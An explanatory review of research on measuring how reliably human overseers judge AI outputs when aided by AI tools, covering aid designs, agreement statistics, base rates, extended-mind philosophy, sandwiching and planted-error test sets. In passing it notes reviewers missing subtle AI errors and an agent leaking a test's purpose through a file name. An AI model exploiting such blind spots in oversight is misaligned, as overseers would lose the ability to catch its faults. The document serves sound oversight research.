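# Measuring the reliability of human overseers who are aided by AI tools

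## What an aided overseer does, and what reliability means

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces or does, and stepping in when something is wrong. As AI systems have become more capable, the people who do this work have started to use other AI tools to help them. A person who uses such a tool is an aided overseer, the tool is the aid, and the system under review is the overseen system. Researchers who study aided overseers want to know how often these overseers judge correctly, and how to measure that.

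Fact-checking offers a simple case. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Some had help from a second AI, which split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. In the study's sample display, the aid splits a sentence about strawberries into two claims, that they contain vitamin C and that they supply a significant part of a person's daily need. One quotation puts the adult requirement at 40 mg a day, and another says 100 g of raw strawberries contains 58.8 mg of vitamin C. The aid's verdict is "Accurate", with 95% confidence.

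The overseer still has to check the aid's verdict. A third quotation on the same screen describes the vitamin content as highly variable, generally 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, but the aid's reasoning about the second claim omits this. At the bottom of that range, 100 g of strawberries would cover an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may be correct anyway, but checking it requires reading the quotations and deciding what counts as significant.

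### Where such judgements go

Developers turn judgements like this into training signals. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If the raters approve of a fault, training reinforces it. Developers also depend on human judgement to evaluate a model before release and to review its work once it is in use. Review during use matters most for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, explains why: nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release leaves gaps.

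How a reviewer is used determines which mistakes are tolerable. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every proposed change to its own code, and by October 2025 the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI designed it differently from the automatic checks it uses in training. A training check can raise many false alarms as long as it misses little, but engineers will soon stop reading a reviewer's comments if many of them are false alarms.

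Unaided judgement falls short partly because of volume and partly because the person may know too little. In the fact-checking study, individuals without the aid were right on 75.1% of ratings across 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote among them was right on 80.6%. The fact-checking AI alone was right on 87.7%. Some of that gap came from inexperience, since raters from the same pool reached 82.7% individually in a later round.

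Practice will not close every gap. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts agree on what a right answer looks like, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are troublesome because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. On those tasks, training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, and it offers an argument rather than a measurement, but its point about human approval applies wherever developers train on it.

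### The problem in general form

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a problem that covers all these cases in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. A model produces text, code or actions, and each output has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it straight away. One or more people say which outputs they prefer, perhaps with a level of confidence. The model is more expert at the task than these people and any AI agents that assist them. Developers then use the ratings to align the model, that is, to bring its behaviour into line with what people want. The question is how to get good outputs when every judge is weaker than the model.

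The assumption that aids are weak matters because most of the difficulty would disappear if people had an aid as expert as the overseen system and good grounds to trust it. Yet experiments and working tools often use an aid roughly as capable as the system being overseen. In the fact-checking study, the sentences came from the Gemini of late 2023 and early 2024, while the aid was a specially trained Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search engine, so the aid was probably at least as capable as the overseen system. OpenAI's code reviewer and the code generator it checks use the same underlying model. Good results with a strong aid may not carry over to a weak one.

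### Kinds of aid

**Critique.** An AI critic points out possible flaws and leaves the person to check them. In an early experiment from 2022, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) recounts, people with AI assistance found more flaws in summaries of texts. Critics also waste time when they are wrong. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

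A critic built this way will leave some real bugs unreported, and teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee that the code has no bugs.

An **evidence retrieval** aid finds sources and quotations that bear on the question. It may stop there, or also reason from them and give a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested these versions separately, because a person who sees a verdict can accept it instead of drawing their own conclusion from the quotations.

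**Opposing arguments.** In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and the person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one side produced no gain. The result is encouraging but modest, because guessing would score 50% and the design ensured that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help otherwise. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version for fact-checking and found no improvement.

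**Splitting a task into parts.** The aid breaks a question that is too big to judge into smaller ones that a person can handle. In 2021, researchers applied this to summaries of whole books, using a model that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tests a more recent version, in which the AI fills in the parts it is confident about and leaves the rest to the person. On one set of questions about world cultures, the AI filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

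Real aids mix these kinds. The strawberry display splits the sentence, retrieves evidence and adds a verdict on top.

### Consistency and correctness

"Reliable" has two meanings, and confusing them can make a poor overseer look good. In psychological testing, it usually means that judgements are consistent, so the same person gives the same judgement on another day or a second person gives it independently. In everyday speech and much of the philosophy of knowledge, a reliable judge is one who is usually right.

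Consistency is the easier of the two to measure, because it needs no answer key. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science. The average kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.67, about two thirds of the way from chance to full agreement. Kappa does not measure how often the reviewers were right.

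Suppose 20 of 100 sentences are inaccurate. An aid marks ten sentences as inaccurate, five of them correctly. Two overseers follow the aid every time, so they agree on all 100 sentences, kappa is 1, and they give the same answers a week later. Yet both overseers miss 15 of the 20 inaccurate sentences.

Overseers who are usually right must agree fairly often, but overseers who agree may both be wrong on every item. If two overseers are each right on 90 of the same 100 items, they can disagree on at most 20, since at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of error even without an answer key, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the overseers are right.

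How weak depends on whether the judges err independently, and AI judges often do not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three other AI judges was the same wrong answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation of errors within panels of identical AI judges, where 1 means they always err together. For one family of models, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark, so the extra panel members added almost nothing. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

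People can share errors even without an aid. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite decades of research on systematic distortions in human judgement, such as estimates that drift towards a number the person has just seen. A shared aid may add to the problem. Shi and colleagues looked at questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had answered wrongly. Groups of three people working alone got 36.7% of these right, while groups whose members chose from a list of Sonnet's suggested answers got 20.6%. The comparison is observational, so the aid may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is consistent with people adopting the aid's mistakes.

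### Ground truth and base rate

To measure correctness, a tester needs ground truth, which is the right answer for each test case, established independently of the overseer. It should also be independent of the aid, or an overseer who copies the aid will score too well. In the fact-checking study, three specially trained raters from a different pool than the participants labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the correct one.

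Such labels are still human judgements, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes about its own answer key. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. If one in ten labels were wrong on a set of yes-or-no questions, the most this standard allows, a perfect overseer would score only 90%. Some questions may not have a knowable answer. Jain and colleagues give moral reasoning as an example of a domain where there may be no good way to produce labels.

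Correctness also depends on the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are flawed. The two overseers who copied their aid were right on 80 of 100 sentences. Someone who marked every sentence accurate without reading it would have scored the same, because only 20 were flawed.

The base rate also affects how likely an objection is to be correct. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 items, catching 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly objecting to 10% of the sound ones.

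| Base rate | Flawed items caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 80 | 67% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 | 7% |

The overseer is equally skilled in both rows, but in the second, more than nine in ten objections are mistaken, and whoever receives them may start to ignore them. The table is also based on the doubtful assumption that skill stays the same as flaws become rarer. AISI notes that people who audit AI systems may see a stream of material that is nearly all fine, and that it is hard to stay attentive in those conditions.

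### From correct judgements to effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, possibly supported by technology, monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a correct judgement helps only if someone acts on it. A radiologist who notices that an AI tool has missed a bleed on a brain scan, for example, also needs the authority and time to change the report.

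They describe three grades of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection:** the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together do better than either alone, a result known as complementarity.

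Success at one grade is weak evidence of success at the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants readily identified the fault when the agent's code visibly failed, but when a defect passed the available checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. Error detection also doesn't guarantee synergy, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the sound work.

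In this framework, the aid is part of the oversight, along with the people who use it, and Gaube and colleagues ask organisations to document both how the aid might fail and what those people can do. If a fact-checking aid omits a relevant quotation and so causes the person using it to miss an error, the oversight has failed, even if the person was careful.

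## Deciding whether to measure the person, the tool or the two together

An aid can make oversight fail even when the person is careful, so anyone who tests aided overseers has to decide whether to score the person, the aid or the two together. Suppose a person using an aid judges 95 of 100 sentences correctly. That score may be due mostly to the person or mostly to the aid, or it may be one that neither could reach alone.

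Since the 1990s, philosophers have debated the related question of whether a tool can be part of its user's thinking. They still disagree, but the debate has produced a careful account of what it means to trust a tool completely, and overseers can make mistakes when they trust an aid in this way.

### Otto and his notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that tools outside the head can be part of a person's thinking, a view philosophers call extended cognition. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can imagine a shape turned through 90 degrees, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers compare this with an imagined player whose brain implant turns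 shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, so does the button's, because the two differ only in where the work happens.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends their argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role in his life as a memory does in hers.

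Not every tool qualifies. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a strong candidate:

- **Constancy:** Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he finds there as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

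Clark and Chalmers treat the first three conditions as crucial and leave open whether the fourth is necessary. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the view, Clark explains automatic endorsement more fully. The user should not usually scrutinise the information critically, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. Clark thinks Google on a phone fails this condition.

Someone could steal or alter Otto's notebook, but Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga's memory is not safe either, since she might drink too much or a surgeon might tamper with her brain. They also describe Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes that the museum is on 51st Street and walks there. On this account, an error in a fully trusted tool is itself an error in its user's beliefs.

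### The objection from coupling

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of extended cognition of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a person's thinking from the fact that it interacts closely with the thinker. The paper opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, a nerve makes a muscle contract but is not part of the muscle.

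Adams and Aizawa argue that showing a tool is part of thinking requires an account of what makes any process a thinking process. In their account, thinking involves states that, unlike the words in a notebook, have meaning without social convention. It also involves particular kinds of causal process, which on present evidence occur only in brains.

The original argument partly answers this objection, because it depends on what the notebook does as well as on Otto's closeness to it. Otto could not use a rock to find 53rd Street, even if he always carried and trusted it. Clark adds that some thinking does use conventional symbols, as when someone pictures overlapping circles to solve a problem about sets. Adams and Aizawa respond that convention determines what circles on paper mean, but a mental picture of them may get its meaning in some other way.

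Clark thinks science may yet find causal regularities that cover both brains and tools. Adams and Aizawa think the evidence suggests otherwise. They argue that brains can process language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while consumer electronics cannot. AI systems now do both, so these examples no longer support their case, although a system could match those abilities and still work on different principles from a brain.

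### An aid that nobody questions

An AI aid can easily meet the first two conditions. The fact-checking aid that Jain and colleagues tested, for instance, could be on the overseer's screen for every sentence, with its quotations and verdict in plain view. Automatic endorsement is a problem, however, because an overseer who accepts every verdict without scrutiny has stopped checking, and the pair will then catch exactly the errors that the aid catches.

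Otto can reasonably trust his notebook without questioning it, partly because he judged each entry before he wrote it down. An AI aid produces a new verdict for each sentence, and nobody has judged that verdict before the overseer sees it.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a language model, used well, is "consulted, not extended". They also report that Clark, writing with Smart and Clowes in 2025, sees a convergence between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents before answering. That similarity does not remove the difficulty about endorsement, because a model can retrieve the right document and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

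A tester who looks only at the pair's accuracy can easily overlook automatic endorsement. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items and is right on 950. One overseer accepts every verdict. Another corrects 30 of the 50 wrong verdicts but also overturns 30 of the right ones. Both finish with 950 correct answers. Then an update makes the aid worse, so that it is right on only 800 items. If the second overseer goes on correcting and overturning verdicts at the same rates, the scores separate:

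| Overseer | Correct when the aid is right on 950 | Correct when the aid is right on 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 950 | 800 |
| Questions some verdicts | 950 | About 895 |

The second overseer could tell, more often than not, when the aid was wrong, but this did not show in the total score until the aid got worse.

An overseer can endorse some of an aid's outputs without endorsing all of them. One who has often compared the aid's quotations with their sources might come to trust the quotations but still question the verdicts. Clark and Chalmers similarly allow that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals without being part of the customer's mind in any other respect.

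### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, define a looser relationship, in which the person need not automatically endorse what the tool produces. A cognitive extender is something outside the person that works closely with them to improve their thinking, and removing it takes away at least all of that improvement. In their translation example, someone who sends a whole novel to a translation program has outsourced the job, while someone who works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy passages and correcting output that makes no sense, is using an extender. An overseer could use an aid in this second way and still act as a check on it.

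Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A with an extender E, and A[∅] for the same person after losing it. Suppose an overseer caught 60% of errors before ever using an aid and catches 80% with it. If the rate returns to 60% without the aid, the whole benefit depended on having it. A fall to 50% would suggest that the overseer had also lost skill, while a fall to only 70% would suggest that they had learned something lasting from the aid. A tester needs a measurement from before the overseer first used the aid to tell these cases apart.

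Hernández-Orallo and Vold want certification to cover people using a working extender and, above all, what happens when the extender changes or stops working. They also note that a company might get around a law that forbids an AI system to act alone, or requires a person to supervise it, by employing people who use extenders and leaving the responsibility with them. If such an overseer accepted all of the AI's verdicts, the company would formally comply while the AI made the decisions.

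### Whether the overseer should notice the tool

The philosopher Michael Wheeler proposed to prevent automatic endorsement through design. The proposal uses "transparent" in a special sense. A skilled carpenter attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, so philosophers who study experience describe the hammer as transparent in use. (Elsewhere in AI, a transparent system usually means one whose workings people can understand.)

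*Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (Naeem and Hauser, 2024) sets out Wheeler's reasoning. A tool can become part of the mind only if it is transparent, meaning that people do not notice it as they use it, and people are unlikely to spot the faults of a tool they do not notice. Because AI systems sometimes make strange errors, such as failing to recognise an obvious car, Wheeler wanted designers to stop them from becoming transparent, so that users would keep paying attention to them. Wheeler's later work seems to move towards a middle position, and *Entre la transparence et l’intrusion des machines intelligentes* (Wheeler, 2023) explores what it is like to work in close partnership with such machines.

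In *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject the claim that a tool must be transparent, meaning unnoticed in use, to count as part of the mind. If they are right, a noticeable aid could still be part of its user's mind. Users might still catch a noticeable aid's mistakes more easily, which a tester can check by comparing a noticeable design with an unobtrusive one.

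Naeem and Hauser think Wheeler's remedy is too sweeping. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user. An early version fails to mention doors. One user, Amna, keeps walking into them, so she has to think about the device constantly. In time she learns to rely on it when it speaks and to conclude nothing from its silence. Once this is a habit, she can stop thinking about the device and still form mostly true beliefs. On this view, her way of using the tool has to be reliable, even if the tool itself has faults.

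Amna learns because she finds out about her mistakes at once. Someone who wrongly approves a sentence or a piece of code may never find out, so they may never learn which of the aid's outputs to ignore. Testers can supply some of that feedback by using cases whose answers they know.

Even feedback may not be enough when faults are rare. Naeem and Hauser describe a version of EarSpeak that overlooks one table in a hundred, which gives the user little chance of finding a pattern. For AI tools that make many subtle errors, they reach a conclusion close to Wheeler's, that designers should keep such tools noticeable while people use them.

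### Who deserves credit for a correct verdict

Naeem and Hauser's alternative comes from virtue reliabilism, a theory of knowledge they draw from the philosophers John Greco, Duncan Pritchard and Orestis Palermos. Process reliabilism, a simpler theory, requires only that a belief come from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Virtue reliabilists add that the person must be right because of their own abilities, and so deserve credit for it. Consulting an aid can become one of those abilities, but only if the person has integrated the aid with the rest of their thinking, so that they would notice if it stopped working properly.

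An overseer who accepts every verdict from an excellent aid does not meet this standard. Most of the overseer's beliefs would be true, but if the aid began to fail, the overseer would still accept its verdicts.

The standard does not require the overseer to understand the aid's inner workings, which even its developers may not understand. Naeem and Hauser describe two ways to meet it. The first is to learn when the aid is reliable and, ideally, why. If nobody can explain why, expert testimony or the aid's track record may still help. The second is to use the aid for a long time on many kinds of case, until a bad output contradicts enough of what the person already believes to make them suspicious.

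To reject the aid's output, the person needs a reason to doubt it. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a particular output is false. For example, a cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting an important vein knows from training that surgeons must handle that vein with great care. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the source, such as a flickering display on a calculator.

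Experts' knowledge of a subject gives them many more reasons than other people have to accept or reject an answer. Naeem and Hauser imagine Faiza, who is not an expert, asking a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows that the deep sea is dark, so she can reject the answer that they get it directly from the sun. If the chatbot answers that they eat certain rocks, she knows nothing that would help her judge whether this is true.

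Faiza is in a similar position to the overseers AISI describes, whose system has more knowledge of the task than they do. These overseers will have the least basis for rejecting a particular output on the subjects where they most need help, so they will have to rely more on signs that the tool itself is unreliable. For this reason, Naeem and Hauser want AI tools to show a confidence level and, when something has gone wrong, to fail visibly instead of giving a best guess.

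Their cases are imaginary, so they do not show how often real overseers develop this kind of sensitivity. But a tester can check for it directly by showing a person outputs in which the aid has gone wrong and counting how many the person catches. The test must also include sound outputs, so that suspecting everything does not earn a good score.

A long record of correct verdicts is no substitute for being able to recognise when a tool fails. Naeem and Hauser mention an earlier version of Pritchard's view, on which a person could integrate a process just by using it without trouble for long enough. They set it aside because trouble-free use does not teach anyone to recognise a failure.

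### Effects with the aid and effects of the aid

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on a distinction that Gavriel Salomon and colleagues drew in 1991. Effects *with* a technology are changes in what people achieve while using it, and effects *of* a technology are what stays with them when they later work without it.

The tests are for employers who want to know how well someone works with an AI assistant. Candidates first complete a piece of work with the AI, and markers judge the result regardless of whether the candidate or the AI drafted it. The AI is then turned off, and candidates answer short questions about what they submitted. An answer is marked right if it describes the work correctly, even if the work itself is wrong. The questions therefore measure whether candidates know what they submitted, separately from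 whether the work is good. Peh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

In oversight, the effect with the aid is the quality of the verdicts the person and the aid reach together. A tester has to measure this on the pair, because separate scores for the person and the aid predict it poorly. Peh and colleagues point to ChatBench, a 2025 study in which an AI's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of people working with it. They also cite Riedl and Weidmann, who found in 2026 that people's ability when working with AI is a distinct trait from their ability when working alone.

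The effect of the aid is harder to measure, because an aid can fail in more than one way. It may be unavailable, and a test with the aid switched off shows whether the person could work without it. It may also be available but wrong, which the tester can check for by leaving the aid's output on the screen and making some of it faulty. The aid doesn't help the person on those items, so any error they catch is one they found themselves.

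A person who does well without the aid may still defer to it when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues found that groups scored lower when they used Claude Sonnet's suggestions on questions it had got wrong, which a test with the aid off would not have revealed.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that safety should be assessed for the person and the AI together. They suggest measuring how closely their decisions track each other, or how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure uses ground truth, so an overseer who rightly agrees with a good aid could score the same as one who copies a bad aid. Adding the pair's accuracy would help, but it may still not show whether the person is checking anything, as in the example of the two overseers.

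Different decisions therefore call for different tests:

| Decision | What to test |
|---|---|
| Whether to use a team's verdicts, for instance as training data | The pair, with the aid they will actually use |
| Which of two aids to adopt | The pair, with each aid |
| Whether the aid could do the job without a person | The aid alone and the pair, on the same items |
| Whether someone is qualified to oversee | The person, with an aid that is sometimes wrong |
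| Whether oversight could continue during an outage | The person, with the aid off |
| Whether to accept an update to the aid | The pair, with the new version, including cases where it is wrong |

An organisation that relies on the pair's verdicts, and also counts on the person to catch the aid's failures, needs evidence on both.

A tester can measure the person, the tool or the two together without deciding whether the tool is part of the overseer's mind. Clark and Chalmers could describe a well-integrated person and tool as one extended thinker, and Adams and Aizawa would describe them as a thinker with a tool, but both sides could agree on how many of the verdicts were right. If the tool failed, one side might call it a fault in the overseer's mind and the other might say that bad information had reached that mind, but the tester would plant the same errors and count how many were caught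 in either case. Extended cognition is also compatible with testing the person separately, since Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people carry with them everywhere are of interest in their own right.

The philosophical question may matter more when people are deciding who is to blame for a mistake. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask who is responsible when a doctor extended by a diagnostic system makes one. The mistake looks more like the doctor's own if the system is part of the doctor's thinking, but more of the blame may belong to the manufacturer if the system is a separate product.

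## Finding test cases whose right answers are known

To score anyone's verdicts, a tester needs cases whose right answers are known. But people need aided oversight most on questions that nobody can readily answer, because if an expert could settle each question in a minute, a developer could ask the expert instead.

Testers get around this by looking for cases where they can know the answer and the overseer cannot. An output's consequences may be clearly good or bad, as AISI notes, so a tester can sometimes learn the answer by waiting to see them. Otherwise, the tester can ask people who know more or have more time, run a mechanical check, or plant an error in sound material. All of these methods sometimes give wrong answers.

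### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a method called sandwiching, which places an AI model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to match the judgements of the more capable group without their help. For example, people who cannot code might oversee a coding model, or people who rely on a dictionary to read French might oversee a translation model. The experts can then assess how well the overseers did.

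Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants could chat with a model that often made mistakes. They answered 100 exam questions on specialised subjects, and 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words with a limit of five minutes each. The time limit is an easy way to put participants in the position of non-experts, because ordinary readers with enough time can supply the correct answers.

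| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues had trouble finding participants who fitted the design. On each task, one of the five participants knew or read so much that they beat the model without its help, and the researchers left that person out of the results. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real oversight.

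Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may have come from participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't, which raises accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake. For their own experiment, they picked questions that non-specialists would find difficult and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time.

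Later studies cover a wider range of tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part judges the document. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,886 questions from nine existing sets, covering subjects from science to spotting deception. Existing questions are convenient but may be too easy for the AI. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of one factual set right, which left almost no mistakes for people to correct.

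Sandwiching also stops working at the limit of what experts know, and experts make mistakes below that limit too.

### Outcomes and mechanical checks

Testers can use outcomes to score cases whose right answers no expert knew at the time. They record the overseer's verdict on a forecast or an engineering design, then score it once the result is known. By then the AI tool may be out of date. The record will also be lopsided, because people mostly see the consequences of what the overseer approved. If an overseer rejects a software change, nobody runs it, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

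Mechanical checks are much faster. To test someone who reviews code, a tester can run the code against software tests that the reviewer has not seen. But the software tests may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a well-known set of programming problems. The auditors examined about a quarter of the set, the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions.

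A check can also pass bad work. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn business problems into mathematical ones and write code to solve them. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that reached the reference value still misrepresented the problem. For instance, a model might turn "exactly two" into "at most two" and still reach the reference value because the best plan uses two.

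Machine-checked proofs are stronger evidence, since a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, a programmer might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

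### Building a set of seeded errors

Seeding works even where no mechanical check exists, because the tester knows what they changed. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), Mills developed the method in 1972 to estimate how many errors remained in a program. Suppose one engineer plants 20 errors, and a colleague finds 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. If the colleague finds natural errors at the same 75% rate, the program had about 40 natural errors, and about ten remain. In practice, the method has estimated the number of easier errors well and the number of difficult ones badly. People who plant errors have trouble imagining the ones that programmers make without noticing.

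The best starting point is therefore a record of real failures by the overseen system, which the tester can recreate in fresh material. Without one, a list of known error types helps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, listed 62 types, drawn partly from a checklist for spotting problematic medical trials, and planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version was far too easy for the AI reviewers, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. In the final version, all seven errors that no AI system caught were deletions.

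Test cases should vary in difficulty by design, so that the results show where an overseer starts to fail. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors of four types at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They made three damaged copies of each paper, with one error of each type per copy, to avoid packing unnaturally many errors into one copy. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, which suggests that the severity levels matched how hard the errors were to catch. The same design would suit human overseers if each person saw only one copy of a paper.

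Zubeldia and colleagues also gave every reviewer a copy with nothing planted in it, to count false alarms. Overseers should not know that a particular item contains an error, since they would then keep looking until they found one.

But unaltered material can have faults of its own. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer who misses the planted error may have found a real one that nobody knew about. Automatic scoring cannot reliably distinguish such a discovery from a false alarm, so someone has to examine the unexpected objections. Li and colleagues did much of this work in advance by having specialists confirm that 484 examples were sound.

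Overseers must also not be able to tell that the errors were planted. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) gives the example of planted code with obviously machine-generated variable names. In a physics paper, flipping a sign at random makes the algebra inconsistent, so a reviewer can catch the error without understanding the physics. A better planted error applies a formula outside the conditions where it holds and carries the result through the rest of the paper. To check for giveaways, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained AI classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Small classifiers struggled, but larger ones did better. Testers can also make harmless edits to the error-free items, so that signs of editing no longer point to an error.

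Finally, someone other than the person who planted the errors should confirm that each one is an error. With code, part of this check can be automated. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in machine-learning programs. They then applied each change on its own to the working program, measured whether performance fell, and set aside changes that made no difference. A human expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real code.

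For written material, a second team has to confirm that each alteration introduced an error. They should see the original and altered passages side by side, in random order, and say which is wrong and why. If they saw only the altered passage, they would miss some subtle errors, and discarding the cases they missed would leave only the easy ones.

### Comparing seeded errors with natural ones

Even careful seeding can produce errors that are easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Clumsily planted errors stand out, and people who try to fool a reviewer may produce subtler errors than the system would make. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic tended to miss, and these were harder to spot than a collection of natural bugs. However, the natural bugs had been collected because a person had already caught them. Any comparison with errors from past reviews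 has this problem, because errors that everyone missed were never recorded.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by having specialists label 6,292 natural AI outputs in full, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They then tested the same detectors on these, on 1,266 outputs with planted errors and on the sound examples. A tester could do this on a smaller scale with human overseers by taking a random sample of the system's real work, paying experts to check it thoroughly, and seeing whether overseers catch similar shares of natural and planted errors of each type.

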